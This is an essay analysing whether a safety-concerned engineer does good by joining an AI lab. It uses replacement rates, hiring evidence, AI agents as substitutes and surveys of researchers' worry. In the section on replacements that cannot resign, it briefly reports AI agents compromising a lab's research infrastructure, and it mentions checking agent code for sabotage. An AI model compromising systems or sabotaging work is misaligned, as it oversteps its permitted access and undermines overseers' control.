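Christiano is probably right about the long run, at least in industries where each extra worker adds less than the one before. His argument is weaker for a lab that is growing quickly, where another good researcher may still be worth many times her salary. Such a lab sets its hiring bar at the minimum ability a person needs to be useful, and it won't hire people who would slow their colleagues down just because a few candidates turn down its offers. Someone who expects the decisive period in AI to last two or three years should also give little weight to an adjustment that takes five.

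A long queue of applicants doesn't show which kind of hiring a lab does. A lab may reject hundreds of people for a job and still have nobody else it would accept, so the engineer needs to know how many of the rejected applicants met its standard. Threshold hiring may also make her alternatives more valuable. Aaron Tucker, another commenter on the post, pointed out that if firms can't find enough good people, the best charities probably can't either. An engineer whose refusal would leave a lab job empty may therefore find a job at a safety organisation that would stay empty without her, and both facts count against joining the lab.

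There are only a handful of leading labs, so each may also have some power over pay. Such an employer may have to pay similar staff more in order to attract one more person. 80,000 Hours argues that this makes a newcomer's effect on employment slightly larger, and q slightly lower, because the cost of hiring rises more steeply than pay does. This argument leaves out the newcomer's effect on the employer's incentives. If one more person would stay after a pay cut, the employer saves more by cutting everyone's pay, and the cut drives some other people away. When supply and demand are straight lines of equal slope, a newcomer adds half a job in a competitive market but only a third of a job with a single employer, so q is 0.67 instead of 0.5. The effect is smaller if labs bargain with each researcher separately, since they can then hire one more person without raising everyone's pay.

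### One lab or the whole industry

The value of q also depends on which market the engineer considers. 80,000 Hours describes an extreme case, a single firm among many identical ones. The firm can hire as many people as it likes at the going rate, but nobody will work there for a cent less. Supply to that firm is infinitely elastic, so its q is 1, even if it is hard to draw more people into the industry as a whole.

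The lab fills its post easily because it can hire from its rivals. If it replaces the engineer with someone from another AI lab, that lab is then a person short and may recruit from a third. The total number of people working at AI labs recovers only when a lab hires someone who wasn't already at one.

Suppose each lab fills nine in ten of its vacancies and hires four-fifths of its people from other labs. If the engineer declines, there is a 0.18 chance (0.9 × 0.2) that the lab hires someone from outside the industry, which returns the industry to its old size. There is a 0.72 chance (0.9 × 0.8) that it hires from a rival, which then has a vacancy and the same chances of filling it. If Q is the refill rate of the whole industry, then Q = 0.18 + 0.72Q, so Q is about 0.64. The numbers are invented, but under them every manager could truthfully tell a candidate that the lab fills 90 per cent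 of its posts, even though each refusal would shrink the industry by more than a third of a post on average. In the main example, accepting does good at a refill rate of 0.9 and slight harm at 0.64.

If the engineer is worried about how fast the whole industry is moving, she should use the industry's rate. She shouldn't also count the displaced candidate's move to a rival lab, as in the displacement chain of the previous section, because the industry's lower rate already includes such moves.

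The distinction also matters to someone who picks the lab she considers most careful, because she can't assume that joining it adds one person to its staff. If she declines, the lab may fill the post by hiring an engineer from a more reckless rival. If she accepts, that engineer stays at the rival. The careful lab has a full team either way, so the extra worker she adds to the industry is in effect at the rival. She may still be right to join if she would do the job better than he would or press harder for safety.

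The supply of workers to the whole industry is less elastic than the supply to one lab, because people outside the industry need time to learn the work and many can't or don't want to do it. Supply is probably least elastic for people who have already trained the largest models, since labs are almost the only place to learn how. For this group, the replacement rate could be high at a single lab but close to zero across the industry, at least for a few years.

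### When new workers arrive

Researchers have measured displacement in other labour markets. The cleanest test was in France, where the employment ministry paid private agencies to give intensive help to young graduates who had been out of work for months. Each adviser looked after 30 people instead of the usual 120. If the help only let clients take jobs that other job-seekers would have got, an ordinary trial would overstate the benefit, because it compares people who get help with people nearby who don't, and some of those people would have lost jobs to the clients.

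Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used two lotteries to get around this. They sorted 235 local employment areas into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, the first lottery set the share of eligible job-seekers in each area who would be offered help at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. The second lottery picked the individuals. They could then compare people who got no offer in areas where others did to people in areas where nobody did.

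After six months, unemployed men offered the programme were 5.1 percentage points more likely to have a lasting job than men in the same areas who weren't. But the men without an offer were 3.9 points less likely to have one than men in areas with no programme. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from other men missing out on jobs. The men with an offer were only 1.2 points more likely to have a lasting job than if there had been no programme, and that difference could be due to chance. The researchers were surprised to find no displacement among women. Overall, they estimated that the programme produced about two new jobs for each one it took from someone else, which is a refill rate of about 0.5.

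Later evidence raises the figure. In the journal article of the same name, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) report that the gains at eight months were temporary and that the programme had very little net benefit. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies, adds that only 35 per cent of those offered the programme enrolled, so losses among those who didn't enrol partly cancelled the gains of those who did. It also found that displacement was greatest where eligible job-seekers competed for a limited number of jobs. In the 2012 results, men not offered the programme lost 5.5 points in weak labour markets but only 1.7 in strong ones, too little to distinguish from zero.

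An AI lab hiring in a boom is more like the areas with strong job markets, which suggests a low q. The programme also made people better at finding work but not at doing it, so employers had little reason to create posts for them. A lab does have a reason to create a post for an unusually able engineer. But a specialised team with a few openings and many good applicants is more like the places in France where vacancies were limited and the programme caused the most displacement.

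The people in American mathematics in the 1990s were more like those in AI research. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. They were far more productive than the average American mathematician. The two countries had specialised in different areas during decades of isolation, which allowed Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, to compare Americans who worked on the subjects Soviet mathematicians favoured with Americans whose work hardly overlapped with Soviet research.

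The number of posts barely changed. Mathematics departments that awarded doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. In the leading departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. People from the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe made up 13 per cent of new faculty in 1991–92, while unemployment among new American doctorates in mathematics reached 12 per cent. The president of Harvard and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American departments, and all refused.

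The émigrés displaced some American mathematicians. Young mathematicians were about ten percentage points more likely to move if their department hired an émigré, and Americans of all ages who moved from such departments typically went to places that published far less. Others stopped publishing, some perhaps because they had gone to Wall Street. Borjas and Doran used the Americans' earlier records to predict that the Americans would publish about 9,480 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They actually published about 8,870, and the émigrés added 370, so the total was statistically indistinguishable from the prediction.

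These figures suggest a q near 1 even in one of the most specialised jobs. A post that demands rare ability can still have a close substitute if the employer's budget is fixed and more people are trained than can find posts. However, paper counts may exaggerate the effect. Journals have limited space, so a better mathematician's paper partly replaces a weaker one regardless of who gets the jobs. The émigrés' work also attracted somewhat more citations than the work that disappeared, although this difference too was small enough to be chance.

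The comparison with AI labs is weakest on funding. Unlike Harvard's mathematicians, a lab can raise money from investors on the promise of its researchers' future work, and a famous recruit may help it do so. But researchers at a lab share a limited supply of computing power, much as mathematicians share limited journal pages. If a newcomer's experiments run on chips that a colleague would otherwise have used, she adds less research overall than she produces herself, even if the lab created a new post for her.

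### When workers leave

For someone already at a lab, the question is what happens after they leave. Firms that lose staff are often in trouble or badly run, so comparing them with other firms would be misleading. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying sudden deaths. In German social security records, they found about 34,000 full-time workers under 65 who died while employed at a small firm and had no long illness or hospital stay on record in the previous five years. They matched each firm with a similar one that had no death.

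Some of the workers who died would have left within a year anyway, so the average firm lost 0.87 of a worker per death in the first year. Its total employment fell by only 0.34 of a worker, which means it made up about 60 per cent of the loss, mostly by hiring and partly by keeping people who might otherwise have left. The shortfall was 0.12 in the second year and close to zero after that. So q is about 0.6 if only the first year matters, but closer to 0.9 on average over five years, because the total shortfall is only about half a worker-year.

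Jäger and colleagues find that when a worker died, firms raised the pay of the remaining staff, especially those in the same occupation. The size of the raises suggests that replacing someone costs between 65 and 278 per cent of a year's salary. They also estimate that the cost is higher where few people nearby have the same occupation, though the direct evidence on hiring in such places is mixed. When a manager or a highly skilled worker died, the pay of colleagues in other occupations fell, as one would expect if those colleagues were less productive without that person.

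High costs don't stop a rich employer from filling a post, and AI labs are much richer than German workshops. The typical worker in the study was a 46-year-old man with an apprenticeship, at a firm of about 14 people that wanted to stay roughly the same size. A lab researcher is likely to be harder to replace than he was. But an engineer who turns down an offer takes no knowledge of the lab's systems with her, and the lab may have recently interviewed a runner-up. As a lab-level figure, 0.6 is probably too low for most declined offers, even in the first year, though it may be about right for a resignation. In both cases, it doesn't measure the industry's rate, since the German firms may have hired their new workers from one another.

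Some scientists in Nazi Germany could not readily be replaced. When the government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, some science departments lost a much larger share of their staff than others. Allied bombing later destroyed buildings and equipment just as unevenly. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the two kinds of damage. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much output normally varied, and the loss persisted in the long run. Output fell a quarter as much when a department lost 10 per cent of its physical capital, and it later recovered.

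A department can fill every vacant chair and still produce less, so a count of filled posts would have missed much of the loss. If q counts people, it could have been close to 1 even though the work the dismissed scientists would have done was never made up. When a researcher of that calibre stays away, the lab's loss depends on the skill gap between her and her replacement, and the share of posts refilled matters very little.

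The German departments also lost many people at once, under a regime that barred the same scientists from every other university in the country and soon went to war. A lab that loses one researcher can recruit worldwide. American mathematics departments also had plenty of able people to choose from, which helps to explain why total output there hardly depended on who held the posts. An engineer deciding about a lab job is probably as easy to replace as the American mathematicians were if the interviewers had trouble choosing between her and the runner-up, but closer to the German scientists, who were hard to replace, if the lab had searched for a year before finding her.

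## How AI labs hire

The engineer needs to know how labs recruit to judge whether her situation is more like that of the American mathematicians or the German scientists. The best recent figures come from Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026 and so had to disclose its staff numbers and pay. These figures are less useful for judging Google DeepMind and Meta, whose AI teams can also bring in engineers from the rest of a much larger company and so probably fill vacancies more easily.

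### Growth, pay and vacancies

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that this was more than five times as many as at the end of 2024. The company had $112.4 billion in cash in June, according to Mowshowitz's review of its filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A lab with that much cash has little reason to turn away anyone useful, and if it hires everyone above its bar, q is low.

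Anthropic told investors in a filing that talent is one of its main advantages and that immigration limits could make hiring harder, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*. It also called competition for staff exceptionally intense, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, and offers base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. The salaries are better evidence of that competition than the warnings, which prove little because companies list even unlikely risks in such filings.

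High pay can accompany either a shortage of people or a queue of applicants, however, so it helps to look at how pay changed as Anthropic grew. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports staff costs of $1.711 billion for the latest quarter, about 3.5 times the figure a year earlier. Nearly two-thirds of the latest figure was stock, and the rest comes to roughly $460,000 per employee per year. Over about the same period, the company tripled in size, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The cost per employee therefore rose by only about a sixth while Anthropic added some 3,500 people.

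If better pay alone had attracted Anthropic's new staff, the elasticity of labor supply to the company would be about 7. With an elasticity of demand of 1, the standard formula would give a q of nearly 0.9. That is probably too high, because the prospect of a share listing also made the same job more attractive, and because sales and finance staff, who may cost less than researchers, grew as a share of the company. Still, a lab that can triple its staff in a year without raising pay much further is not desperately short of acceptable candidates.

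The number of vacancies also suggests, though weakly, that the lab can find suitable people. Free Press Journal counts more than 600 open roles, or about two months' growth at the past year's pace. A lab that couldn't find suitable people would probably have more open roles. But one advertisement may cover several posts, and a lab that hires everyone who meets its standard may leave an advertisement up permanently.

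*Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI and the president of Microsoft's AI platform among the senior people Anthropic recruited from rivals that year. Five executives are weak evidence of how labs hire ordinary engineers, but they suggest that a lab fills its top posts largely from other technology companies. The industry's refill rate for such posts is therefore probably well below the lab's.

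### The 80,000 Hours reply

80,000 Hours gives little weight to the replacement argument in its review of lab jobs. It says that although hiring rounds are imperfect, someone who gets an offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the labs are short of talent, so one more capable person means more work gets done. It also considers replacement usually too hard to model to be an important factor. And if the work is harmful, it says, common-sense morality counts strongly against doing it, even if it would happen regardless.

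The point about skill is the hardest to answer because it holds even if q is 1. The point about salaries is weaker, since Anthropic's figures are consistent with a queue of applicants as well as a shortage. Christiano's reply to Kuhn also applies to the point about the difficulty of modelling, because not knowing q is no reason to treat it as zero.

An anonymous adviser quoted in a footnote to the review makes a related argument for taking capabilities jobs. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so the adviser reasons that one more researcher would increase the field by only a six-thousandth, while the skills and connections gained could be worth much more to safety later. This argument is about one person's share of the work, so it doesn't depend on whether someone else would take the job. But even that small share could do great harm, because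 a six-thousandth of the deaths in a catastrophe that kills everyone is more than a million. 80,000 Hours says it is wary of such reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions, though it doesn't rule it out.

The charity last substantially updated the review in August 2024. Since then, AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have begun to work more hours at Anthropic than people do. The review doesn't cover the possibility of an agent being the replacement.

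### Estimates by role

How hard it is to replace someone varies widely between jobs at a lab, so a single figure for the whole lab would hide large differences. Senior researchers are the hardest to replace because few people outside the labs have trained the largest models. Demand for these researchers is also growing. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company is hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

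Research engineers, who build and run the software that experiments depend on, have skills that many other firms also use, so a lab can hire them from outside the AI industry. Junior engineers face the most competition. Their share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The number of junior hires may not have fallen, since it would be unchanged if total technical hiring tripled over the same period. But when a junior candidate declines one of these jobs, several other qualified people almost certainly want it.

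The evidence conflicts on how easily labs can replace safety researchers. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, someone about to join a lab's safety team writes that many more people want these jobs than the labs have room for, but can't tell whether the next-best candidate would be much worse. 80,000 Hours thinks some safety posts are very hard to fill because they demand years of experience and a detailed understanding of the risks. Labs can also move their own staff into safety. OpenAI's researchers did 77 per cent more documented work on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, and the company credits new recruits and existing employees who changed focus, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A candidate who turned down a safety post would do some good if that led the lab to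 fill it with somebody from capabilities work.

Labs can hire policy staff from governments, law firms and think tanks, and operations staff from almost any large company, so both are probably easy to replace. Administrative jobs are a partial exception, because Anthropic has added few of them as AI assistants take over scheduling, email and routine paperwork.

The ranges below are judgements, not measurements. They are in numbers of people and cover the year after a candidate declines. The last column combines the previous two, using the previous section's calculation, which assumes that each lab recruits partly from its rivals.

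| Role | q at one lab | Assumed share of hires from rival labs | q for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | 0.4 to 0.7 | 80% | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Research engineer | 0.7 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Safety researcher | 0.6 to 0.9 | 30% | 0.5 to 0.85 |
| Policy | 0.8 to 0.95 | 20% | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Operations | 0.85 to 1 | 10% | 0.85 to 1 |

In the main example, accepting does good only if q is above about 0.67. For a senior researcher who worries about the whole industry's speed, q is far lower. The research engineer's range includes values above and below 0.67, so she can't settle the question from labour-market evidence alone. In policy and operations q is high enough, but accepting does good only if there is also a concern gap, which is hard to imagine for someone who processes invoices. For a safety researcher whose work does more good than harm, a low q is a reason to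 accept, because the work doesn't get done if the post stays empty.

### Chips and staff

These estimates count people, but if computing power is what limits a lab, an empty desk may cost it little research.

Anthropic spends more on chips than on people. Mowshowitz quotes a newspaper report that it spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. Its staff cost $3.152 billion in the same half-year, according to EconoTimes. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that it has also committed more than $500 billion to six suppliers over a decade. But this spending doesn't prove that chips are what limits the lab, because an input that costs less can still be the scarce one.

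Better evidence comes from OpenAI's report on its own research, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), which describes computing power as another limit on progress, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased model Astra over fears about the model's hacking ability. According to the report, the computing power going to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, but the amount going to other models rose enough to offset about 85 per cent of the fall. Researchers had found other uses for the chips, and they would presumably do the same if a colleague's post were empty.

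A survey at OpenAI hints at how much research output a lab would lose if it had fewer staff. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its computing power. Suppose that these two losses would be equally bad, that doubling both staff and chips would double a team's output, and that a one per cent change in either has the same percentage effect on output however much of each the team has. Then losing one per cent of staff reduces output by about 0.4 per cent, and losing one per cent of chips reduces it by about 0.6 per cent.

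On those assumptions, when a typical researcher is missing, her colleagues use her chips to make up about 60 per cent of her work. If q is 0.5, then half the time someone else fills her post, and the rest of the time colleagues cover 60 per cent of the work, so on average about 80 per cent of it gets done without her. This estimate relies heavily on answers to a hypothetical question, but it shows how a shortage of chips can strengthen the weak version of the argument.

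A shortage of chips reduces how much a new hire adds mainly when the hire is an ordinary researcher. Someone who finds a way to train the same model on half the chips is most valuable at a lab that is short of them, and colleagues can't make up for that person's absence by running more of their own experiments. The shortage also matters less over time if better researchers help the lab raise money for more chips.

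### AI agents as replacements

In the November report, OpenAI estimated that the share of assigned research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from researchers giving the agents different tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, 35 per cent of those to launch them, and 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

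The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62 per cent more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, more than Anthropic spends on an average employee excluding stock. Running its own agents presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price, though. In another small poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the company's newest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

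Agents can do much of the work of a missing hire. At OpenAI's success rates, they could do about half the job of an engineer who spent 40 per cent of her time monitoring training runs, 30 per cent launching them and 30 per cent writing code to run finished models. Financial Express reports that about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers, and a fifth of its software-engineering managers, said they were hiring less because of AI. In such a team, q may be low because no other person gets the job, even though much of the work still gets done.

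Agents also make each person the lab does hire more productive, and the agents need people to direct them. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first part of 2026 needed at least one human intervention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck. Even outside the technical teams, an employee who read everything their agents produced would spend half the working week on it. If the engineer's colleagues already have more agents than they can check, they can't simply add a few more to cover her empty post.

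The two effects oppose each other. Suppose q is 0.6, so that without agents her joining would add 0.4 of an engineer's work. If agents could do half the work in an empty post, she would add only 0.2. If agents also tripled an engineer's output, and could do half of that larger amount without her, she would add 0.6. With half the work covered, she adds more than she would without agents only if agents more than double an engineer's output.

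It isn't clear that they have. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's engineers contributed code about 5.1 times as often in May 2026 as in December 2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and, according to Infobae, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which by itself would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the same multiplier applied to one engineer, she would add slightly less than she would have without agents.

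Agents affect junior and senior staff differently, which an average doesn't show. They are best at the well-defined tasks that labs used to give beginners, while a researcher with good ideas can now test many more of them. When OpenAI's researchers named the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the early stages of training said they had developed ideas together with an agent, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. Agent use is also growing so fast that any estimate is soon out of date. At the rate Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, use measured by value would grow 64-fold in six months. A candidate who accepts an offer now may find that agents do most of the job by the time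 she has settled in.

### A replacement that cannot resign

The strong version of the argument compares the engineer with a careless person, but if the lab would give her work to AI agents instead, she has to compare herself with them. Even a careless person may refuse to do something extreme, or resign and talk to a journalist. An agent may also refuse an instruction, but it can't resign, and the lab can retrain it or switch to another model. Agents can also cause trouble themselves. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. An agent may therefore be a worse replacement than any human candidate, which seems to strengthen the case for accepting the job.

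But an applicant who takes the post doesn't remove the agent from the lab. A person who lost the post to her might go and write accounting software, but the lab can use the agent and the chips it runs on for other research. The agent then does about as much harm elsewhere in the lab as it would have done in the post, so v_r and w_r are nearly equal and there is almost no benefit from displacing it. In the main example, accepting then does up to 0.6 units of harm, and less if she uses chips that her colleagues would otherwise have used for the same kind of work.

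The exception is a job in which it matters who makes a decision. If she would check agents' code for signs of sabotage, or decide whether a safety test was good enough, having her there instead of another agent could prevent harm even if that agent did just as much work elsewhere. An engineer hired mainly to produce more code has no such advantage over an agent. Jobs that involve these decisions may be becoming more common. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for independence and judgement over technical expertise, and OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release its models.

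## Who the replacement would be

If the lab would hire another person instead of handing the work to agents, the engineer has to compare herself with that person. Caring more about safety than the replacement is a reason to accept the job, but if the job is harmful, being better at it is a reason to decline. People who use the strong version of the argument tend to mention only that they care more about safety.

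### The skill gap

Suppose 100 people apply for one post and their ability follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. On average, the best applicant will be about 0.36 standard deviations better than the second best. (About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) This lead shrinks as the pool grows, from an average of 0.54 with 10 applicants to about 0.29 with 1,000, because a bigger pool has more people near the top.

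A lab has to estimate ability from interviews and tests, though. If those results correlate at 0.5 with how well people later do the job, the top scorer's expected lead over the runner-up at work is half the lead in scores, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The runner-up would then have roughly a 44 per cent chance of doing the job better.

When a lab fills several posts from one pool, the gap depends on the applicant's rank. If the lab takes the top four of the 100 applicants, the fifth-ranked replaces whoever declines. The fourth-ranked applicant's expected lead over the fifth in job performance is only about 0.06 standard deviations, while the first-ranked applicant's is about 0.41. The skill gap is therefore nearly negligible for an engineer who barely got an offer, but not for one the lab pursued for months.

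Converting these figures into amounts of work requires an assumption about how much output a standard deviation represents. If it represents about 55 per cent of the replacement's output, a lead of 0.18 standard deviations means 10 per cent more work. The 55 per cent figure seems high for routine engineering but plausible for research, where one person's good idea can be worth more than a colleague's whole year of work.

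Doing more work than the replacement would adds to the good done at a charity, but in capabilities work it adds to the harm. If the engineer in the main example does 10 per cent more capabilities work than the replacement, the harm from that work rises from 1.0 to 1.1 units, v_y falls from −0.6 to −0.7, and the break-even refill rate rises from 0.67 to 0.78. If she is also 10 per cent better at pressing for safety, the break-even rate falls back to 0.73. But as long as the job does more harm than good, being better at every part of it makes her net effect worse.

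### The concern gap

The main example assumes that the replacement would do only 0.1 units of good on safety. The engineer can't know that about a stranger, and at best knows something about the pool of candidates.

Suppose two-fifths of the remaining qualified candidates are safety-minded and would do as much for safety as she would. There is then a 0.6 probability that the replacement cares less than she does, and the expected concern gap shrinks from 0.3 units to 0.18. On average the replacement would do 0.78 units of net harm instead of 0.9, so accepting does good only if the refill rate is above 0.77. If she would also do 10 per cent more capabilities work than the replacement, the refill rate has to be above 0.90.

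| Safety-minded share of the qualified pool | Break-even q, equal skill | Break-even q, she does 10% more capabilities work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0.91 | None; accepting always does harm |

With that modest skill gap, accepting does harm at every refill rate once more than two-thirds of the pool is safety-minded.

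### What AI researchers think about severe risk

The figure of two-fifths is close to a result from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The survey covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. AI Impacts also asked how likely AI was to one day wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers.

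AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He read the questions and declined, objecting that many took the perspective of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

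For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed nearly 100,000 people in mid-2024 who had published AI papers, and asked them an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered it, about 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use, at 11 per cent, and misuse, at 10 per cent. More than three-quarters of the full sample worked at universities or research organisations, but Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about the same share in industry named existential risk.

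The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry most about misinformation. The concern gap, though, depends on whether someone would act on the worry at work, perhaps by arguing with a manager about a launch date. A person who ranks extinction well below other problems seems unlikely to do that. The safety-minded share of the whole field in 2024 was therefore probably closer to 5 per cent than to 40.

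The answer also depends on how bad an outcome has to be before it counts as severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI in late 2025 and judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results within five years under business as usual. But the definition of a catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which a bad enough series of cyberattacks could cause without threatening anyone's survival. So an engineer who fears extinction can't assume that all these experts would make the choices she would.

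### What lab employees think

Candidates for a lab job come from only part of the field. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, reports that researchers at the leading labs regularly discuss with colleagues the possibility of AI improving itself, and that their superiors encourage this. The academics interviewed were mostly sceptical. A replacement hired from another lab has probably at least heard the case for worrying.

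The nearest thing to a count of worried employees is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* estimates, from a tally made the day the letter came out and staff numbers on LinkedIn, that 9.8 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind had signed.

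Signatures are a loose measure of concern. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signer from Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic. On the other hand, the staff numbers include salespeople and office managers, and some worried employees surely kept quiet. Nearly a quarter of the signers on an early copy of the list, which GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, had withheld their names.

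Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote when he resigned that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks well, Nolan reports. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, replied that more senior employees are more concerned. These are impressions, and Coxon had just quit in protest, but they fit the letter's figures. An unconcerned replacement seems more likely at OpenAI or Google DeepMind than at Anthropic, and in a junior post than in a senior one.

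Even a worried replacement may not behave as the engineer hopes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that people inside a lab may use "a 10 per cent chance of doom" as shorthand for deep uncertainty about a new technology. Two colleagues who both give that number may disagree about whether it is a reason to delay a release.

The gap in concern may also narrow after she joins. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns new staff to expect their views to drift towards their colleagues', and suggests that the typical lab employee is less frightened than a worried recruit. Owning shares in the company could also make her less worried. A replacement who arrived with no worries would drift too, and at a lab like Anthropic he might become more worried. If both would end up close to their colleagues' views, their levels of concern would differ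 less after three years, when the models will be more powerful, than on the first day.

### Labs that screen for their mission

A lab can also change its pool by screening applicants for commitment to its mission. Suppose that 40 per cent of qualified candidates are safety-minded, and that 90 per cent of them pass an interview about the mission, compared with 50 per cent of the others. About 55 per cent of those who pass are then safety-minded, so the chance of a less concerned replacement falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The interview also eliminates about a third of the qualified candidates, which makes the post harder to refill. Both changes weaken the case for accepting the job.

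Advertising a mission may have a similar effect before anyone reaches an interview. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) reports in its literature review that Hedblom, Hickman and List found a firm attracted substantially more applicants when it advertised its work as socially oriented. More applicants make the post easier to refill, but if they apply because of the mission, the replacement is also more likely to share the engineer's concern.

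Commitment to a lab's mission differs somewhat from concern for safety, however. If the mission is to build powerful AI before less careful people do, the interview may favour candidates who are worried but determined to keep going. Coxon described Anthropic's staff in roughly these terms. Such an interview would screen out some of the most worried applicants along with the careless ones. A replacement who passed it might insist on better tests, but would be less likely than a more doubtful engineer to argue for stopping.

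### Safety teams and capabilities posts

These differences suggest that the "someone worse" premise is weakest for jobs on safety teams and strongest for the capabilities jobs where joining may do the most harm.

The first half of that claim holds up well, because people who choose to work on a danger tend to believe in it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an extreme example of this self-selection, from the audience at a Harvard event about existential risk. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer to nearly the same extinction question that AI Impacts had asked researchers was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean. Applicants to safety teams are surely a more mixed group, since the jobs are also prestigious and well paid. But *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* describes a whole generation of capable people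 who care about making AI go well ending up at the labs. This evidence counts against Halberstadt's prediction that a safety post would go to someone indifferent to existential risk. Even so, if the work does more good than harm, someone who would do it better than the next worried applicant has sufficient reason to take the post.

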